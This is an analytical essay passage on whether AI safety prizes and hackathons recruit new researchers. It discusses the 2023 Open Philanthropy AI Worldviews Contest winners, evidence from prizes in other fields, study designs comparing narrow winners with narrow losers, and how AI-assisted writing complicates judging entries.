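A hackathon can also help participants without any follow-up from Apart. Renan Araujo, who ran one for about 30 people in Brazil in April 2023, describes a participant who had attended an AI safety camp but was not working on AI governance. This person led a team, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship. The project report served as a work sample, as the distillation essays had for some of the Berkeley students. Araujo had donated to Apart and was recommending it to other donors, though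 he said he was less sure about the quality of the research.

Apart could separate the effect of its mentoring from the effect of choosing good people by holding a lottery among applicants it judged about equally good. The people accepted and the people turned away would differ only by chance, so a later difference in their careers would measure what the Studio or the fellowship added. Apart says it has more qualified applicants than it can support, so it already has to turn away people who might do well. Following them up would take little work, since many would already have given Apart their LinkedIn profiles.

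Such a study would need several cohorts. Suppose 40 applicants got fellowship places by lottery and 40 did not, and a year later 12 of the first group and six of the second had jobs in AI safety. The fellowship would seem to have doubled their chances, but a gap that large would appear by luck about one time in ten even if the fellowship had no effect. To measure the effect of the hackathon weekend itself, an oversubscribed hub such as Bogotá would have to give out some of its places by lottery and keep in touch with the applicants it turned away.

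## Whether prize money and winning change careers

Apart's hackathons pay winning teams about $1,000 each, so few people can have entered one for the money. Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest awarded prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Even the smallest was more than anyone won for a proposal in the ELK contest or the AI Alignment Awards. If large sums bring outsiders into AI safety, some of those outsiders should be among the contest's winners.

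### Large prizes for changing a funder's mind

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays on one of two questions. The first was how likely someone is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply learn to do nearly all economically valuable work. The second was how likely humanity would be to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if someone built it by 2070. Two thirds of the marks were for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third for clarifying the concepts.

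Open Philanthropy's contest replaced one with much larger prizes, run by the Future Fund. The Future Fund was a grantmaker financed by the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and both collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy accepted anything first published since 23 September 2022, partly to encourage people who had started essays for the earlier contest to publish them.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, whose names the organisers withheld so that entrants could not tailor their work to one judge's beliefs. David Thorstad, a philosopher, objected that a foundation would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own staff on such a panel. Schukraft shared his worry about groupthink, and expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. But the purpose was to change the staff's thinking, and an outside judge could not easily tell what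 would do that. This is a good reason for a sponsor that wants ideas to use its own staff, but it makes the prize a weaker credential, since an economics department has little reason to care what an anonymous panel of grantmakers found persuasive.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and six winning entries. Palisade's Misalignment Bounty later drew more than twice as many submissions, though its entries were simpler and its top prize was $1,000.

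| Winner | Prize | Background | Category at the deadline | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin | $50,000 shared with Mazlish and Chow | Doctoral student in economics at MIT | Hobbyist or newcomer | Assistant professor of economics at Virginia |
| Zachary Mazlish | Shared | Economics | Unclear | Economist at Oxford |
| Trevor Chow | Shared | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Computer science, alignment research | Probably insider | Continued to write about AI risk |
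| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Forum posts on alignment | Probably hobbyist | Unknown |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Economist trained at Stanford | Hobbyist or newcomer | AI programme officer at Longview |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Research on safe agents at Oxford | Insider | Postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Health economics | Hobbyist or newcomer | Unknown |

Cohen is the clearest insider. ML Anthology's *Cohen, Michael K* lists papers he wrote from 2020 onwards on agents that behave safely, several with Marcus Hutter, who had shared first prize in a round of the AI Alignment Prize. Pope had done alignment research with MATS and posted a long research agenda a month before the deadline. If Cohen and Pope were the only insiders, insiders won two of the six prizes and $75,000 of the $225,000.

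### Economists with an argument

At least four of the eight winners came from economics. A contest that pays for arguments the judges haven't considered should favour people who bring methods from other fields, and two of the winning essays used such methods.

*AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, 2023) argued that lenders should demand higher interest rates once they expect transformative AI, because people who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead, have less reason to save now. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so the essay concluded that either such AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

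In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used a type of uncertainty analysis that is standard in health economics. Many models of AI catastrophe consist of steps that must all happen. If each step's probability is uncertain by a factor of several, a low value for any one step makes catastrophe unlikely, so most plausible combinations give a low risk. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7 per cent, whereas his method gave a best estimate of 1.6 per cent.

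Bates called his credentials in AI risk "lapsed" and warned that some of his terms might be ten years out of date. But he had contest experience, having won $25,000 in 2022 for two essays on uncertainty in charity evaluation, in a competition for criticism of effective altruism.

### Whether the money recruited anyone

Freitas-Groff is the person the contest is most likely to have recruited. His doctorate dealt with the effects of policy on future generations and the economics of animal welfare. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff*, he now investigates possible AI grants at the same funder as Harrison Gietz, a winner of the Berkeley contest. His work there includes research on whether AI systems could have minds of their own. But he had already held a fellowship from the Forethought Foundation, which supported research on how to benefit the long-run future, so people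 close to AI safety knew him before he won $37,500.

Halperin stayed with the subject without changing profession. He worked at Uber and an investment firm before his doctorate, and now studies monetary economics, growth and AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Basil Halperin*. He was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates in an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He doesn't work mainly on AI safety, so he doesn't count as a recruit, though a funder might still be pleased to have an economics professor who takes the question seriously.

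He and his co-authors posted their essay on 10 January 2023, two months before the contest formally opened, so the prize did not prompt it in any simple way. They may have known that a contest was coming, because Open Philanthropy had said so late in 2022. Bates had written his essay for the Future Fund, whose larger offer probably did prompt it. Wheaton explained in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that he had merged and updated two earlier posts to enter. At least half the winning entries therefore existed in some form before their authors prepared them for this contest.

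Cohen continued the research he was already doing. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safe AI, now lists him on its team page, and he has written papers with Bengio since winning. So one of the eight winners may have been an outsider who moved into the field, and there is no evidence that the contest caused the move.

The Berkeley students did at least as well for much smaller prizes. Four of the eight who won between $500 and $2,500 now work in AI safety or fund it. Age probably explains much of the difference, because an undergraduate is about to choose a career anyway, while someone finishing an economics doctorate has spent years preparing for one. Large sums might matter more to someone without a salary. A first prize would have paid for 15 months of Thane Ruthenis's work at the rate he budgeted as an independent researcher, but none of the winners whose jobs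 are known was in his position.

The contest may not have given Open Philanthropy many new ideas either. When a reader asked how much the essays had changed its views, Schukraft replied under the winners' announcement that he would not interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton". He also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had not entered. Open Philanthropy considered the institute's forecasting tournament on existential risk the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

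### Counting how long winners have been around

Open Philanthropy had run another contest in 2022, the Cause Exploration Prizes, in which people suggested new areas for it to support. The contest was not about AI, and the top prize of $25,000 went to an essay on pesticides that damage the nervous system. One reader noticed that many of the winners and honourable mentions were new to the Effective Altruism Forum, where entrants had posted their essays. Of the 26 with a visible joining date, the median had joined in 2021. Only three had been posting for more than five years.

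The organisers of any contest whose entrants post on a forum could repeat this count in an hour. It would miss some experience, since a public-health specialist with a 20-year career may open an account only to enter, and someone who has read the forum for years without joining also looks new. For AI safety, the date of a person's first public work on the subject would be a better measure. Organisers would also need the same dates for the losers. If the median winner joined in 2021 and the median entrant in 2022, the judges favoured people who had joined earlier, even if most winners were fairly new.

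Open Philanthropy also offered $200 to everyone who made a good-faith submission, a standard most honest beginners can meet. With just over 150 entries, this came to about $30,000, compared with $70,000 for the top four prizes. One reader had heard from a couple of people that they might not have been able to submit without the $200. This is thin evidence, but there is even less on how a $50,000 prize affects who enters.

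People may have learned little from seeing who won these prizes. Nine of the ten entries with the most votes from forum readers received a prize or an honourable mention, although the organisers said they had relied mainly on blind, independent review. But two of the four top winners were surprises. No trader in a prediction market on the results had bet on the essays about sickle cell disease or shareholder activism. A prize is most likely to change an author's career when it surprises people, because authors whom readers already admire need it less.

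### Studies of prizes in other fields

Researchers have studied contests and awards in science and business with much better data. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, 2010) examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online after their own laboratories struggled with them. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged solutions without knowing who had sent them. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely the solver was to win. Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani treat as further from the centre of the scientific establishment, also did significantly better than men.

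This is the best evidence that open calls find overlooked talent, and it fits the success of the economists in 2023. But the scientists chose which problems to attempt, and a chemist probably attempts a biology problem only after seeing a promising approach, so the finding doesn't mean that a randomly chosen outsider would beat a specialist. The companies could also test a solution, which is rarely possible with an essay on the shutdown problem. Finally, the study covers who wins but not what they do next, and a chemist who solved a biology problem could take the money and go back to chemistry.

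Economists estimate the effect of winning by comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell did this for small companies that US Department of Energy officials had ranked for research grants. A first grant of up to $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent. She also studied competitions in which start-up founders present their plans to judges. Winning a round helped a start-up raise outside money, even after accounting for any cash prize.

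*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) compared young scientists in the Netherlands who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further research money, a difference of about €180,000. The two groups' scores had been almost the same, so ability can't explain the gap. Part of it arose because the narrow losers applied for fewer grants afterwards.

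*Early-career setback and future career impact*, by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019), followed 561 narrow winners and 623 narrow losers of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Narrowly losing raised the chance that a scientist would permanently disappear from the agency's records by more than ten percentage points. The losers who stayed later published more highly cited work than the narrow winners. This may be partly because the weaker losers left, but the researchers found that their departure could not explain the whole difference.

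All of these awards were larger than most AI safety prizes, and most of the awards paid for future work. A scientist who wins a grant can hire people and run experiments, whereas Pope won $50,000 for an essay he had already finished. The studies make it plausible that an early win can change a career, but they are weaker evidence of what $1,000 from Apart or $5,000 from ARC would do.

A prize can also affect people who never competed for it. Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, matched topics whose researchers had won prizes with similar topics that had no prizewinners. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics gained 37 per cent more new researchers than the matched topics. This may again be a selection effect, since the juries may have picked topics that were about to grow anyway. But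 the result is consistent with the case of the LessWrong reader who began working on alignment after seeing who had won the AI Alignment Prize.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

The AI Worldviews Contest shows how the comparison would work for AI safety. The organisers planned to choose at least 24 finalists and then six winners from them. Schukraft wrote that he could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing other winners. If luck largely decided which finalists won, the winners and the losing finalists were much alike beforehand, and a later difference between them is probably due to the prize.

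An evaluator would start with the judges' scores, recorded before anyone had decided how many prizes to give, and select the entrants who scored just above and just below the prize cutoff. They would then check that the two groups had similar jobs, earlier safety work and stated career plans at the deadline. After two years, they would look up everyone in both groups in the same way, rather than rely on survey replies. The effect of winning would be the share of narrow winners working in AI safety minus the same share among narrow losers.

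Suppose there were exactly 24 finalists with one author each, and that four of the six winners and six of the 18 losers were working on AI safety two years later. The winners' rate would be 67 per cent, double the losers' 33 per cent. But even if the prize had no effect, there would be about a one in six chance that at least four of the winners would be working on AI safety.

The next table gives the group sizes a study would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, assuming that 30 per cent of narrow losers enter the field.

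| Narrow winners who enter the field | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 40 |
| 50% | about 90 |
| 40% | about 350 |
| 35% | about 1,400 |

Excluding Apart's hackathons, the contests described so far gave out somewhat more than 100 main prizes, many of them to entries that scored well above the cutoff. Even if every score were available, pooling them would reveal only a very large effect of winning. The effect of merely entering would be even harder to measure. CAIS assumed that its trojan contest had an effect equivalent to about one researcher in 100 changing subject. If one entrant in 20 would have joined the field anyway, detecting a change of that size would take about 8,000 entrants and as many similar people who did not enter.

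The comparison requires a score and a traceable name for everyone who narrowly won or lost, but none of these contests has published that information. ARC, the AI Alignment Awards and Richardson named only winners. The rankings from the trojan challenges come closest, but some of the teams are anonymous. Apart's judges rank every hackathon entry, and a single event has produced over 200 reports, so Apart could assemble large enough groups within a few years. Organisers could do the study themselves or pass the records to a researcher, without publishing losers' names.

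Even a clear gap between narrow winners and narrow losers would combine the benefit of winning with any harm from losing. Suppose that 30 per cent of a group of entrants would have joined the field without the contest, and that afterwards 35 per cent of the winners and 20 per cent of the losers did. The measured effect would be 15 percentage points, but because a contest has many more losers than winners, fewer people would have joined the field overall. The Dutch scientists who stopped applying show that losing can discourage people, as do the beginners who seem to have given up on the AI Alignment Prize. To rule out a net loss, an organiser would need a third group who wanted to enter but could not, which a lottery for hackathon places would provide.

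### Contests among other ways in

Without such studies, the next best evidence is what people say brought them into the field, and few mention a prize. Gabriel Wu changed his plans after a friend argued with him, and Apart's alumni credit a hackathon, a fellowship or a mentor. None of them says money made the difference. Apart selected its alumni's accounts for fundraising, but it had no obvious reason to play down its prizes.

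A fellowship gives someone months of paid time, supervision, and colleagues who may later recommend them, while a cash prize provides only money, after the work is finished.

Contest winners have often already held a fellowship or worked with a research program. Pope had worked with MATS before he won, and Freitas-Groff and Elliott Thornley had both held fellowships. Sam Marks, however, won first and joined MATS afterwards. A survey that asked researchers only whether they had ever won a contest would count all four in the same way. It would also need to ask what they did first and what they had been planning to do at the time.

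### Judging people when AI can write the entry

A contest can identify talent only if the entry reflects the entrant's own ability. When someone asked in March 2023 whether entrants could use ChatGPT to produce text, Schukraft replied that entries had to be entirely the entrants' own work, apart from passages they marked as someone else's, and that they could quote AI-generated text as an example. Even then, the rule depended on entrants' honesty. AI agents now write much of the world's code and prose and can run experiments, so a judge has little chance of telling which parts of a report a person could have produced alone.

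AI help hardly matters to a sponsor who is buying ideas, because a solution to the shutdown problem is still a solution if an AI system helped produce it. For a contest meant to find people, AI help undermines the main evidence of an entrant's ability. Contests in explaining research are the most affected, since a language model can turn a difficult paper into a clear essay in minutes. In 2022 Wentworth could infer from Adam Khoja's essay explaining Wentworth's work that Khoja was about ready for MATS. The same essay today might show only that its author had chosen a good paper and asked a model for an introductory example.

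Banning AI would be hard to enforce, and it would test people on a way of working that few researchers still use. People who use an agent can still show research skills, such as choosing a question, noticing that the agent's result is wrong and knowing what to try next. AI also helps some of the people open contests are meant to reach, such as a biologist who can't program or someone writing in a second language. Organizers may therefore get more entries from newcomers but learn less from each one.

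Theoretical computer scientists have already faced this problem. The programme committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers are both allowed to use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. The committee also limits each author to five submissions and makes submissions public under their authors' names.

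A video ties the work to a person willing to be seen explaining it and takes far less of the judges' time than an interview. But an entrant could read an AI-written script, and a confident speaker may seem to understand more than a shy one. Live questions are harder to prepare for. A judge could ask an entrant why they rejected an obvious alternative, or what result would have changed their mind. The ELK contest came close to live questioning when Xu asked Scott Viteri for revisions by email, although an entrant could now have an AI system write those too.

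Interviewing every team would take too long in a large contest, but only the teams near the top need to be interviewed. Apart's hackathon for the Global South drew 216 reports and recognised 13 of them. Interviewing the best 26 teams for fifteen minutes each would take six and a half hours in total, which the judges could split between them. The organisers would also meet 13 teams that narrowly missed a prize, and could ask them what they planned to do next.
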